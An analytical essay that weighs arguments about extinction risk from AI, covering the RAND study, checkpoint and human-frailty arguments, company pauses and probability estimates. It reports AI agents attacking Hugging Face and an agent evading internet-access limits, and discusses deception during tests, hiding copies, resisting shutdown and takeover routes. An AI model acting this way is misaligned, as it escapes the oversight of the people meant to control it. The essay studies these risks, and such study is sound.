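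Faster progress isn't proof either, because a company that doubles its spending on computers should improve its models faster even if AI contributes nothing to the research, just as chipmakers kept Moore's law going by spending more. It would be better evidence if the time between equally large improvements kept shrinking while staff, money and computing power stayed the same. No company would willingly run that experiment, so outsiders have to estimate how much each factor contributed.

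AI's success in other fields is at most suggestive evidence that it could speed up AI research. Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, wrote in September 2026 that AI had recently solved one of the seven hardest known problems in mathematics. He still thought superintelligence was perhaps some distance away, because solving particular problems very well is different from surpassing people in every domain. A system that can do original mathematics might well be useful for AI research, but progress in AI may also depend on building new chip factories, a constraint that mathematical proofs don't face.

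### Intelligence and power

Walsh's main objection, in CNA's *How would AI kill all humans?*, is that the paper-clip story "confuses intelligence with power". He argues that a superintelligence trying to turn the planet into paper-clip factories would need planning permission, interest groups would go to court, and activists would block the bulldozers. He thinks such obstacles stop even very intelligent people from imposing their will on everyone else, and he mentions the growing resistance to data centres as a real example.

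Most of these obstacles work only against someone who acts openly and respects the courts. The agents that attacked Hugging Face acted without permission. Data centres are a weak example too, because companies keep building them despite the protests. An AI whose plans made money for powerful people might face no more resistance than the data centres do.

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity did. Organizations need time to turn new methods into products, learn to use them and reorganize around them. Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. In their account, people became powerful largely through their tools and institutions, without any great change in their brains, and AI can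 be another such tool. On this view, the task is to keep people in control of AI and limit what any system can do.

Their account of slow adoption is persuasive for hospitals and banks, which have good reasons to be careful. It is less reassuring about companies or armies that fear a rival, since they may hand over control to a system before testing it properly. It also covers only power that people grant to AI, whereas a misaligned system might try to take power without permission.

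Bales and colleagues suggest ways a superintelligent system could gain power. It might run sophisticated misinformation campaigns, develop new military technology or make money on the stock market, which it could use to hire people who don't need to know whom they are working for. People already gain influence in these ways, but a superintelligent system would not automatically succeed at them, and an argument for extinction also has to explain how it would get from influence to killing everyone.

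The usual explanation of how AI could end humanity involves biology. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit, points out in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that many people already ask AI systems which laboratory experiments to run. He says a much smarter system could trick one of them into building and releasing a virus. Soares thinks it might not need a person, because it could use an automated laboratory. Eric Xing, who holds doctorates in both microbiology and computer science, is sceptical. He compares the work to building with Lego without instructions, where temperature, order and environment all matter and one misplaced piece makes everything collapse. He says that if it were easy, designing drugs would be easy too.

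More intelligence might reduce the difficulty Xing describes, since finding the right order and temperature is partly an intellectual problem. But it also takes trial and error, and experiments take time however clever the experimenter is. CNA reports Walsh's example of how far the technology has already come. Researchers at Stanford University used an AI model to design 16 new viruses, sent the genetic sequences to a mail-order laboratory and received the viruses in test tubes. The experiment cost a few hundred thousand dollars at most.

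Walsh still thinks it would be remarkably hard to kill everyone with a virus. Very deadly viruses usually spread less well, because the people they infect die before passing them on. But untreated HIV kills nearly everyone it infects, and it has spread around the world because it takes years to kill them. An attacker could also release a virus in many cities at once instead of relying on it to spread by itself.

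### The RAND study

The most detailed attempt to test whether an AI could kill everyone is *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which RAND published in May 2025. Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* A scientist, an engineer and a mathematician started with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to disprove it. They considered only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to, and they didn't count the collapse of civilization as extinction. They examined three methods an AI might use.

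**Nuclear weapons.** Vermeer thinks some people would probably survive even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads. Humans are too numerous and dispersed for the explosions to reach them all, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland. The fires would also produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs.

**Pathogens.** A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually repopulate the world. The team nevertheless thought that a combination of pathogens could probably be designed to kill nearly everyone it reached. The AI would then have to find and kill the communities that had isolated themselves. The team could not determine whether this was a likely extinction risk but did not rule it out.

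**Changes to the atmosphere.** Ordinary climate change would leave somewhere for people to live, if only at the poles. Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons of them, less than the mass of plastic people produce every year, could make the whole planet uninhabitable.

The atmospheric scenario came closest to refuting the hypothesis. The report calls it "a true extinction threat", in a passage quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), but adds that it is unclear how AI would be instrumental in causing it. The methods could also be combined. A pathogen would not need to be as deadly if nuclear weapons then struck the surviving population centres, and a small population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

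The nuclear finding combines two separate claims. The first is that an AI couldn't currently cause the use of nuclear weapons, because the command systems have strict safeguards. The Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026) reports that RAND said this could change if governments bring AI into the decision chain or an AI gains unauthorized access. The second claim is that a nuclear war wouldn't kill everyone, whoever started it. Weaker safeguards would therefore make a nuclear war more likely without making it an extinction event.

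From the three scenarios, the team derived four things that an AI would need:

- the objective of causing extinction;
- control over key physical systems, such as missile launchers or chemical plants;
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it is doing;
- the ability to keep running without people to maintain it.

According to Scientific American, the team concluded that an AI lacking any one of these would fail. Vermeer adds that someone could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

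The requirements aren't independent, so multiplying their separate probabilities would probably understate the chance that all of them are met. A system capable enough to deceive governments for years would probably also be good at breaking into computer systems and designing robots. The last requirement is currently the hardest to meet, because data centres and power stations need human workers, and an AI that killed those workers would soon stop running. It would become easier to meet if robots took over maintenance, which companies have commercial reasons to want.

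It is more doubtful that an AI would have to aim for extinction to cause it. RAND may be right that nobody could spray a deadly pathogen on isolated villages by accident. But in the standard argument about misaligned AI, people die because a system takes the land, energy or materials they depend on. The study did not examine that route, so it can't show that extinction requires intent.

Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* objects that killing people is easy for anyone who already controls them. An AI in control could order part of the population to kill the rest, or have a few people build weapons under a false pretext. Historical genocides show that mass killing needs little technology. The AI would also have no reason to hurry, since people who had lost control would probably never regain it.

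This answers RAND's point about isolated survivors, since an AI in control could hunt them for centuries. But it assumes that the AI has already taken control. Most of the obstacles in RAND's scenarios, such as the need for secrecy, access and human help, arise before then.

### Less likely, or only later?

Some of these objections make catastrophe less likely, while others mainly postpone it. If improvements become harder to find a little faster than AI gets better at finding them, the simple model still reaches a thousandfold increase, but in 16 years rather than ten. Slower progress would directly make catastrophe much less likely only if the slowdown were severe or progress stopped before AI became dangerous. Thorstad's physical limits guarantee that growth stops at some level, but that level may not be safe, and an AI might be able to overpower people without being a thousand times more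 intelligent than they are.

Delay can indirectly lower the probability of catastrophe. Thorstad argues that if powerful AI emerges slowly, a single system is less likely to dominate the world, because rivals have time to catch up and people have time to learn and react. He adds that a more distant danger is less urgent, because safety methods designed for current systems may be useless for later ones, and later generations may be richer and better informed.

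The value of delay also depends on who is in control. Suppose an AI needs ten years to produce enough greenhouse gas in secret, and inspectors have a 20% chance of discovering the plan each year. The AI has about an 11% chance of going undetected for all ten years, compared with 80% if it could finish in one. Walsh's friction therefore protects people as long as they can still shut the project down, but only postpones the outcome once they can't.

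## Are human failings the real danger, and could people intervene in time?

If people can stop a dangerous AI project while they remain in control, a lot depends on how well they use that control. The Argument from Human Frailty is that AI is dangerous only because of human failings, so fixing those failings would be enough. The Checkpoints for Intervention Argument is that people would have to pass several decision points before an AI could threaten them, and could stop at any of them.

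Swoboda and colleagues reconstructed the premises of both arguments from interviews and opinion pieces. They acknowledge that their versions may not capture everything individual critics think, so a flaw in a premise isn't necessarily a flaw in any critic's actual view.

### The Argument from Human Frailty

In this argument, a frailty is any typical human limitation, such as slow reactions, limited knowledge, bias or recklessness. Organizations have frailties too. A developer might neglect to check its training data, a hospital might trust a system with decisions it handles badly, and a regulator might favour the companies it supervises.

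People who argue this way usually expect serious harm to come well before superintelligence, if superintelligence comes at all. The roboticist Noel Sharkey put many of the dangers down to "the natural stupidity of believing the hype" about AI. The Los Angeles Times commentary that blamed the summer's hacks on careless handlers takes a similar line. In steps, the argument goes like this:

1. AI poses an existential risk only if human frailty plays a part.
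2. If so, people can reduce the risk by reducing the relevant frailties.
3. Therefore, people can reduce the risk in this way.
4. There are good reasons to reduce those frailties anyway, whether or not AI threatens humanity's survival.
5. If 3 and 4 are true, there is little need to spend significant resources on scenarios involving AGI, superintelligence or an AI takeover.
6. Therefore, there is little need to spend significant resources on such scenarios.

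The conclusion follows from the premises, and the fourth premise is hard to dispute. People would want careful companies and well-informed regulators even if AI could never hurt more than a few people at a time. The first and fifth premises are much weaker.

Suppose five research groups, unaware of one another, each publish a harmless result, and together the results make a dangerous system possible. None of the groups was reckless or biased. If a catastrophe could happen this way, the first premise is false. A defender can answer that somebody should have thought about the combination, and that failing to do so is a human frailty. Swoboda and colleagues see some merit in this answer, but it makes the premise trivial. By the same standard, every harm from any technology is due to human frailty, because wiser people would have prevented it. The advice to reduce human frailty then means little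 more than "prevent harm", with no indication of how to do it.

This problem is hard to avoid because the definition counts limited knowledge as a frailty, and nearly every accident involves something that somebody didn't know. The developers of the boat-racing system chose a reward that seemed reasonable. Even if their mistake counts as a frailty, more care would not have prevented it. They needed a better understanding of how trained systems come to pursue the wrong goal, which is the research that people worried about misaligned AI want to fund.

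If a frailty were defined more narrowly, as a failing that a careful, well-run organization would avoid, the first premise would be a real claim about the world. But that claim is probably false, since a careful organization could easily have chosen the same reward.

The fifth premise fails for a different reason. Many house fires start through carelessness, and people have other good reasons to be careful. Fire services still need to study how fires spread, partly to learn which kinds of carelessness matter most. Similarly, an AI company trying to fix its failings in general might check its data for bias and train its staff in computer security. It would probably not ask whether a model behaves well only during tests unless someone had already thought of deceptive alignment. As Swoboda and colleagues point out, finding out which frailties matter may require research into doomsday scenarios.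 Anyone who thinks society lacks the resources for both kinds of work would have to show that.

### Can people mend their failings well enough?

The psychologist Steven Pinker is optimistic that people could intervene in time. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, he notes that death rates from industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95% since their peaks in the first half of the 20th century. They fell because governments and engineers studied accident statistics and changed regulations and designs accordingly, not because people became much wiser. Pinker complains that people who predict disaster from AI write as if this had never happened. He also finds it incredible that engineers could be gifted enough to design an all-powerful AI and foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it.

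The fall in accident deaths is good evidence that institutions can make up for human failings, but it depended on people being able to learn from earlier accidents. Swoboda and colleagues say that humanity probably gets only one chance with superintelligence.

Suppose ten companies each have a 5% chance of a serious lapse every year. Over a decade, they would average five lapses in total. If better habits halve the rate, they would average two or three, which is a great improvement when each lapse does limited damage. But if a single lapse would kill everyone, the chance of at least one matters most, and that falls only from over 99% to about 92%.

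Most real lapses would do limited damage, and incidents such as the summer's hacks provide the kind of feedback Pinker has in mind. His comparison with other technologies is therefore reasonable as long as small failures come first and resemble the big ones. It does not hold for a system that behaves well only until it is powerful enough that it no longer needs to.

Swoboda and colleagues also question whether people can manage the risk at all. They observe that leading experts such as Hinton and Yann LeCun, another pioneer of AI, assess the risk so differently that at least one camp must be fundamentally wrong. That is a fair reason to doubt humanity's judgement, but it doesn't favour either camp, because experts can overestimate the danger as well as underestimate it.

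Swoboda and colleagues do agree that correcting human failings would reduce many serious risks from AI, and it matters most for catastrophes caused by misuse. They reject only the further claim that it leaves little need to study anything else.

### The Checkpoints for Intervention Argument

Someone who accepts both arguments has to explain why people too careless to be trusted with AI would be careful enough to stop in time.

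Pinker argues that even if an AI wanted power, it would remain "an impotent brain in a vat" without human cooperation. It would need faster processors, an energy supply and robots, and it could get them only if people worked to give it control over vast parts of the engineered world. He admits that one can always imagine a "Doomsday Computer" that is malevolent, all-powerful, always on and tamperproof, but he advises against building one.

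Pinker's advice not to build a Doomsday Computer helps only people who can tell beforehand that they would be building one. In the usual story about misaligned AI, the developers intend to build something useful but misjudge its goals or abilities.

Three Canadian academics and a vice president at Google make a longer version of this argument in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues). They note that some species have driven others to extinction by competing with them for resources, hunting or over-consuming them, or changing their environment. They argue that AI could do none of these things unless people first let it.

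People supply AI with its energy, chips and networks. An AI could do without people only if machines took over mining, shipping and all other logistics, power stations, chip factories, data-centre construction and cable-laying. Until then, Richards and colleagues expect a superintelligence to protect people, because it would need them as much as people need the plants that produce oxygen.

An AI with autonomous control over weapons of mass destruction could in theory kill huge numbers of people. But governments would first have to build weapons that an AI could control autonomously, and people should do everything they can to stop governments from doing so, whether or not the AI is superintelligent.

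**Environment.** AI uses a lot of energy, but people decide how far to expand it. "After all, data centers do not build themselves."

Richards and colleagues call these checkpoints "red flags" because they would show when a hypothetical danger was becoming a pressing one. They see this as one reason extinction does not need to be a global priority yet.

They also consider the objection that a superintelligence could manipulate people into building power stations or deploying weapons for it. They answer that the best defence is to work on the manipulation AI already makes possible, for instance by teaching people about it and developing software against it, as companies do with phishing emails. This would help, but phishing still works, and companies put up with it because one employee who clicks on a bad link rarely ruins them. It is unclear whether one person manipulated by a superintelligence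 would do as little damage.

The comparison with plants is only partly reassuring. An AI that needed human labour would have a reason to keep enough people alive and working, but no reason to leave them in charge, just as farmers depend on their cattle but still control them. If the arrangement were permanent, it would probably be an existential catastrophe on the broad definitions, even though humanity had survived.

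Full automation also has no clear starting point. Companies automate one warehouse or one mine at a time because it saves money, and each decision looks like an ordinary investment, so people could pass this checkpoint without recognizing it.

### Before and after superintelligence

Swoboda and colleagues combine these ideas with a remark from 2016 by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. Asked about an AI that was wiping out humanity, Schmidt wondered whether people wouldn't notice and turn the computers off. (He has since said that AI could pose an existential risk, mainly through malicious use.) Their reconstruction has three premises and a conclusion:

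1. A superintelligent AI could become a threat to humanity only after several distinct checkpoints.
2. These include at least the five in the table below.
3. At any checkpoint, people have an opportunity to prevent or reduce the danger.
4. Therefore, people can prevent existential threats from superintelligent AI by making the right decisions at these opportunities.

Swoboda and colleagues place only the first checkpoint before superintelligence. The last column adds what people could do earlier about the other four.

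| Checkpoint | Swoboda and colleagues' placement | What people could do before superintelligence exists |
|---|---|---|
| Building a superintelligent AI | Before | Refuse to build it |
| Giving up control of the resources it needs | After | Keep energy and chip supplies under human control |
| Fully automating the economy | After | Keep some essential work in human hands |
| Giving it access to weapons of mass destruction | After | Keep AI out of the command systems |
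| Shutting it down if it becomes a threat | After | Avoid relying on any system they couldn't switch off |

The division matters because it is easier to withhold something from an AI that doesn't exist yet than to take it away from one that is smarter than any person. The table suggests that Swoboda and colleagues place too many of the checkpoints after the AI has become a threat. Governments can decide about nuclear command systems now, and Richards and colleagues want them to. Only the shutdown itself has to wait until the AI is a threat, and people can prepare for it in advance.

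Another weakness is that the conclusion is only about what people *can* do. A smoker can quit at any time and may still die of lung cancer. Several checkpoints do improve the odds. If each of the five independently had an even chance of stopping a dangerous AI, only about 3% of such systems would get past them all. But the chances are unlikely to be independent, because the same commercial rivalry could lead people to carry on at one checkpoint after another.

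### Does the rebuttal assume too much?

Swoboda and colleagues doubt the later checkpoints would help much, because they think critics underestimate what a superintelligence could do. Besides making money and spreading misinformation, it could find unknown flaws in military networks and hack into weapons that nobody gave it. It would also foresee attempts to shut it down, and could hide copies of itself in many places or threaten to retaliate.

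Critics might reply that this list assumes what they deny. Pinker rejects the idea that intelligence is "a miraculous elixir" that can solve any problem. Knowledge, he argues, comes from testing explanations against reality, and an AI can't do that faster than physical events unfold. He would probably say that Swoboda and colleagues have assumed their hypothetical AI has whatever abilities it needs to win.

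The criticism is partly fair. Being much better than people at something doesn't guarantee success at it. Stockfish is far better at chess than any human, but a good player would beat it if it started without its queen and both rooks. The later checkpoints are meant to give an AI a similar handicap by leaving it without weapons, factories or robots. A superintelligent AI would, by definition, still be extremely skilled, but the definition doesn't establish that it would win, and nobody knows how large the handicap would have to be for people to prevail.

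But critics can't reject the whole list on these grounds. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne divide the argument for existential risk into two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Refusing to build superintelligence would make the first premise false. The later checkpoints are supposed to make the second one false, so anyone who relies on them has to explain how people would stop an extremely powerful AI. A critic who answers that no AI could be so powerful may be right, perhaps because of physical limits on its growth, but is denying the first premise and no longer relying on the later checkpoints.

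Some of the abilities on the list are also much less speculative than others. Hacking is one of the less speculative ones, because agents that were nowhere near superintelligent broke into another company's systems in July 2026. The idea that a superintelligence could hide copies of itself everywhere is more speculative, because a very capable system would presumably need a lot of specialized hardware and electricity, and someone might notice it using them.

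One of Swoboda and colleagues' arguments doesn't assume that an AI has extraordinary abilities. If power grids, banks and telephone networks come to depend on an AI, people might hesitate to shut it down because doing so could cause widespread disruption. People already hesitate to switch off ordinary software that a hospital depends on. Even someone who shares Pinker's view of intelligence therefore has reason to doubt the shutdown checkpoint.

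### Would anyone recognize the danger?

The checkpoint before superintelligence is more promising, but it can work only if people recognize that they are about to build something dangerous and everyone able to build it agrees not to.

Swoboda and colleagues doubt the first assumption because AI models have developed abilities that nobody predicted, and progress can come in sudden jumps. Developers also understand little of what happens inside their models, and the tools for looking inside can produce plausible but misleading explanations, called "interpretability illusions". Experts would therefore probably disagree about whether a new model was dangerous, and companies would have a financial reason to side with the optimists.

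In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company concluded that its own agents were probably responsible only after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack. So one of the world's leading AI companies was slow to notice what its systems had done, even though the victim could report the attack. This makes Schmidt's confidence that people would notice look optimistic.

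People did eventually notice, however, and acted. Anthropic said in August that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, after one of OpenAI's agents got around limits on its internet access, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models. This is roughly what Pinker expects of a safety-conscious society, where engineers stop and fix things that go wrong on a small scale.

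But the companies recognized bad behaviour that had already happened. They did not have to predict what a future model would do, and the systems involved were not trying to remain undetected for years. While a model was waiting to misbehave, there would be no incident for anyone to react to.

Anthropic then went further and delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay on November 30. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes him explaining that Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time, and that no incident had prompted the delay. The company used the time to move staff to safety work, and it fixed more than 18,000 weaknesses in its internal systems. Amodei said the company will wait longer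 if it isn't satisfied by January.

This shows that a company can stop at a checkpoint before anything has gone wrong, but not that the checkpoint is in the right place. Anthropic chose the standard and will decide for itself whether it has met it. As Hubinger said in September, the company did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Fixing thousands of security flaws makes a model harder to steal, but it reveals little about the model's goals.

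### Would competitors stop together?

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause for six months. None did, and companies went on to build more powerful models. Swoboda and colleagues concluded that if laboratories couldn't agree to pause while AI was earning relatively little, there was no good reason to think they would act responsibly when the stakes were highest.

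That inference now looks too strong, because both companies stopped some of their work in 2026, when the stakes were far higher. Anthropic's delay coincided with its stock exchange listing on November 19, which raised $81.3 billion and was the largest in history, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). A company that cared only about its share price would probably not have chosen to fall behind that month.

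Richards and colleagues made a similar inference in 2023. They suspected that most AI researchers didn't want governments to control their field the way they control the nuclear industry, and took this as a sign that the researchers privately thought extinction was unlikely. This inference was harder to defend by the end of 2026, because over 1,300 employees of AI companies had asked for help in pacing the most advanced work, and Amodei was proposing a law that would let a regulator ban the release of a model it considered too dangerous.

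Still, each company decided for itself when to pause and when to resume, whereas the letter had asked for a joint halt. The pauses were also partial. Anthropic continued smaller research projects, which Amodei expects to make up for some of the lost time.

Competition also limits how long any company can wait on its own. Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a company is three months ahead, a six-week delay uses up about half its lead, and the six-month pause requested in 2023 would have put it three months behind. A company that believed it was the most careful might think it irresponsible to let the others pass. 第一财经's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026), a Chinese business report, says OpenAI acknowledged that its September pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

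A checkpoint that depends on everyone stopping is no more reliable than its least cautious participant. Suppose five companies could build a dangerous system and each has an 80% chance of deciding not to. If they decide independently, the chance that all five refrain is only about 33%. At least one will probably build the system, even though each company may look responsible on its own.

This is the usual argument for binding rules, and Amodei makes it himself. In September he called for slower AI development, and in November he wrote that "the only way to ensure widespread compliance is to enshrine it in law." He proposes a federal law requiring companies to assess the risks before each new round of training and before a release. Government agencies or licensed independent organizations would test the models, and outside assessors would work inside the companies with the same access as employees.

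OpenAI published a different proposal on the same day. It would limit how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence and raise that limit as safety techniques improved. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before crossing each new capability threshold. The company said it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that made humanity lose control over its own future. The proposal in effect replaces Pinker's single decision not to build a Doomsday Computer with a series of smaller decisions about how capable to make AI. This is more practical, provided that somebody can measure how close a system is to the limit and that the system doesn't conceal its abilities.

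Neither proposal would bind developers in other countries, and Amodei estimates that the American lead over Chinese developers is rarely more than six to twelve months. An American law could therefore give American companies more time than any of them could take alone, but probably not many years unless China agreed to similar limits.

Anthropic's rules show the effect of competition. The company now waits 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help create the next one, so that improvements don't feed straight into further improvements. But UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* reports that Amodei recommends waiting 60 to 90 days.

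## Can the probability be estimated?

The probability of disaster partly determines how long an AI company should wait before using a new model to build the next one. People in the field call a person's subjective probability of catastrophe from AI their P(doom). Hubinger, for example, puts the chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade above 10%. Well over a thousand researchers have given such estimates in surveys. Some critics think that no such estimate, high or low, should influence what governments do.

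### The case against the numbers

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments restricting people's freedom because of a forecast that nobody can justify to the public, not to forecasting as an academic activity. If two people announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, everyone would ask for their evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI forecasters have no adequate answer when asked for theirs.

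One way to estimate a probability is to look at similar past cases, which statisticians call a reference class. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk of an accident from what happened to comparable drivers. People have suggested the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes for AI catastrophe, but these are little help in estimating whether people will build a superintelligence or lose control of it. Other forecasts have the same problem to a lesser degree. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, notes that a Greek exit from the euro looked unprecedented in 2015 but also belonged to broader classes, such as failed negotiations. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that extinction from AI is far less similar to past events than a Greek exit would have been.

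A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them calculate how big an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture. Researchers have no comparable theory or data for AI. Some forecasters have predicted when AGI will arrive by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a human brain, but that assumption is shaky and doesn't help estimate whether people would lose control.

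That leaves personal judgement, and a good track record is weak evidence that a forecaster's judgement can be trusted here. Someone who is good at forecasting elections may not be good at predicting alien landings. Track records are also little guide to how well people forecast very rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a figure below 1%. If the two forecast different sets of events, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show who was better.

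That number overstates the difficulty. If both forecasters answered the same questions, luck would affect them almost equally, and roughly a hundred thousand questions would be enough under the same scoring rule. If every question concerned an event with a true probability below 1%, about a thousand would be enough. Researchers could therefore, in principle, detect a habit of exaggerating rare risks. They still couldn't be sure that a forecaster who was reliable about floods and coups would also be reliable about superintelligence.

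Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and the forecasting community overlaps with groups that worry about existential risk. They say a high P(doom) has become a way to signal commitment in parts of the AI safety community. These suspicions are reasonable, but selection could also lower the estimates, since someone who expects AI to kill everyone may refuse to work on it.

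### Declining to estimate

A government that declines to estimate the probability still has to decide whether to allow the next model. Suppose a delay would cost $1 billion and halve the chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion. A minister who rejects the delay as too expensive is acting as if the chance of disaster were below 0.2%, even if the ministry never made an estimate.

In a related comment under Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, a reader asked whether uncertainty applies to both sides. The essay claims that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. Judging the direction of an effect takes less knowledge than judging its size, and Narayanan and Kapoor promise to argue for the claim elsewhere. But they can't reject their opponents' forecasts because the future is too uncertain and still rely on their own.

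They advise governments to choose policies that are compatible with a range of estimates and helpful even if the risk is negligible. That makes sense for cheap measures, such as collecting incident reports. For expensive measures, it amounts to assuming that the risk is negligible, because a costly precaution is rarely worth the money unless the danger is real. The commenter wanted policies that also help if the risk is high, and there may be no single policy that meets both conditions.

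Narayanan and Kapoor make a stronger case when they criticize how people use the numbers. They say experts turn vague fears into precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. When Lina Khan chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, she said her P(doom) of 15% made her a techno-optimist, a label Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve for a figure about a thousand times lower.

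Another reader noticed that forecasters seldom say what they assume about people's efforts to prevent catastrophe. If astronomers were certain to deflect any dangerous asteroid, the chance of an impact would be close to zero, but their work would still be necessary. Similarly, two forecasters who agree completely about the technology may give estimates of 5% and 50% because the first expects governments to act and the second expects them not to.

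### Can anyone prove the claim wrong?

Scripps News quotes Khlaaf as objecting that science requires falsifiability "precisely to avoid the nature of religious arguments". An unqualified prediction meets this requirement. For example, the prediction that AI will kill everyone by 2036 would be proved false if anyone were alive in 2037.

A probability is much harder to refute. Someone who gives extinction this decade a 1% chance gives survival a 99% chance, and someone who gives extinction 10% gives survival 90%. If humanity survives, the outcome favours the first estimate by a ratio of only 1.1 to 1. If it doesn't, nobody will be left to compare the estimates. The claim that AI will *never* wipe out humanity has the same defect, because it can't be shown to be right at any date.

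Yudkowsky and Soares leave themselves more open to being proved wrong than most. They will have been wrong if somebody builds a superintelligence with present methods and people live alongside it for generations. But Khlaaf's worry is justified here, because they could defend the theory for a long time by saying that the system wasn't intelligent enough yet or was still waiting for its chance. Scripps News makes a useful comparison with Elon Musk's promise to put people on Mars in five to seven years. Anyone can check whether his company has a lander yet. People who predict catastrophe should likewise say which abilities they expect AI to acquire first, and by when.

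### Multiplying the steps to catastrophe

Breaking a guess into parts can make it less arbitrary. In his paper on power-seeking AI, Carlsmith divided the argument into six premises about the period up to 2070. He gave each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true, and multiplied the probabilities.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building AI systems with advanced abilities, planning and awareness of their situation becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
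| People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| Making such systems safe is much harder than making unsafe ones that are still attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of the unsafe systems seek power in damaging ways | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith published the result, about 5%, in 2021. A year later he said that his estimate had risen above 10%.

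This method lets a critic say which premise has the wrong probability. Someone who thinks the third premise deserves 80% rather than 40% gets a final estimate of about 10%. The drawback is that multiplying many moderate numbers gives a small one. Someone who is 80% confident of each premise gets 26%, and someone who has no idea and assigns 50% to each gets 1.6%. The product also covers only catastrophes in which all six premises hold, so a forecaster would have to estimate other dangers separately, such as a terrorist using AI to make a virus.

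### Multiplying the ways to survive

Cappelen and colleagues start from the other end. They list four "survival stories", each of which would be enough to save humanity:

- **Technical plateau:** the science proves too difficult, so AI never becomes extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make AI extremely powerful.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
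- **Oversight:** people reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of destroying humanity.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. By "destroyed" they mean extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, or a loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices, and they consider the next few thousand years. The probability is

$$P(\text{destruction}) = f_1 \times f_2 \times f_3 \times f_4$$

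where each *f* is the chance that a story fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. If each story fails with probability 0.5, the result is 0.5<sup>4</sup>, or about 6%. At 0.9 each, it is about 66%, and at 0.1 each, it is 1 in 10,000.

Cappelen and colleagues misdescribe that last contrast when they write that the optimist considers survival 6,561 times more likely than the pessimist does. The figure applies to destruction, which the pessimist considers 6,561 times more likely than the optimist does. The pessimist's estimate of the chance of survival is 34% and the optimist's is 99.99%, which differ by a factor of about three.

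The list is meant to shift the burden of proof. A listener can dismiss a story of destruction as speculative, so Cappelen and colleagues want the listener to explain how humanity survives, since that story may be speculative too. For example, a person who gives the two plateaus together an 80% chance must give alignment or oversight at least a 75% chance to keep the risk at or below 5%. They think few people have good grounds for that much confidence, and conclude that the risk is significant, "for example at least 5%".

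It's doubtful that the burden of proof shifts so easily. People who dismiss the risk of an alien invasion don't have to list ways to survive one. Asking for survival stories is fair only if the threat is already plausible, and many sceptics deny that. The two methods are also more similar than they look. Carlsmith's first two premises roughly correspond to the plateaus failing, the next two to alignment failing, and the fifth to oversight failing. His figures therefore imply a 35% chance for the technical plateau, 20% for the cultural one, 74% for alignment and 60% for oversight. These figures are not extreme, and a sceptic who sees them in this form may find it harder to say which should be higher.

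Lists of survival stories have the same weakness as lists of premises, because the estimate depends partly on how finely someone divides the question. An undecided person who gives every story an even chance gets 6% from four stories but only 0.1% from ten. Cappelen and colleagues allow for an extra category of "other survival stories", and giving it an even chance would halve their 6%.

### When the steps depend on each other

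The formula requires the chance that each story fails *given* that the earlier ones failed. In the preprint of their paper, Cappelen and colleagues compare this to being stranded on an island that two boat companies might visit. Working out the chance of rescue requires knowing how likely the second company is to send a boat if the first does not.

People easily forget that condition, which can change the result a great deal. Suppose the world is equally likely to be careful or careless, and each story has a 10% chance of failing in a careful world and a 90% chance in a careless one. Each story taken separately has a 50% chance of failing, so a forecaster who forgets the condition multiplies the four 50% chances and gets a 6% chance that all four fail. The correct figure is about 33%, because a first failure is strong evidence that the world is careless, which raises the chance that the second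 story fails to 82%.

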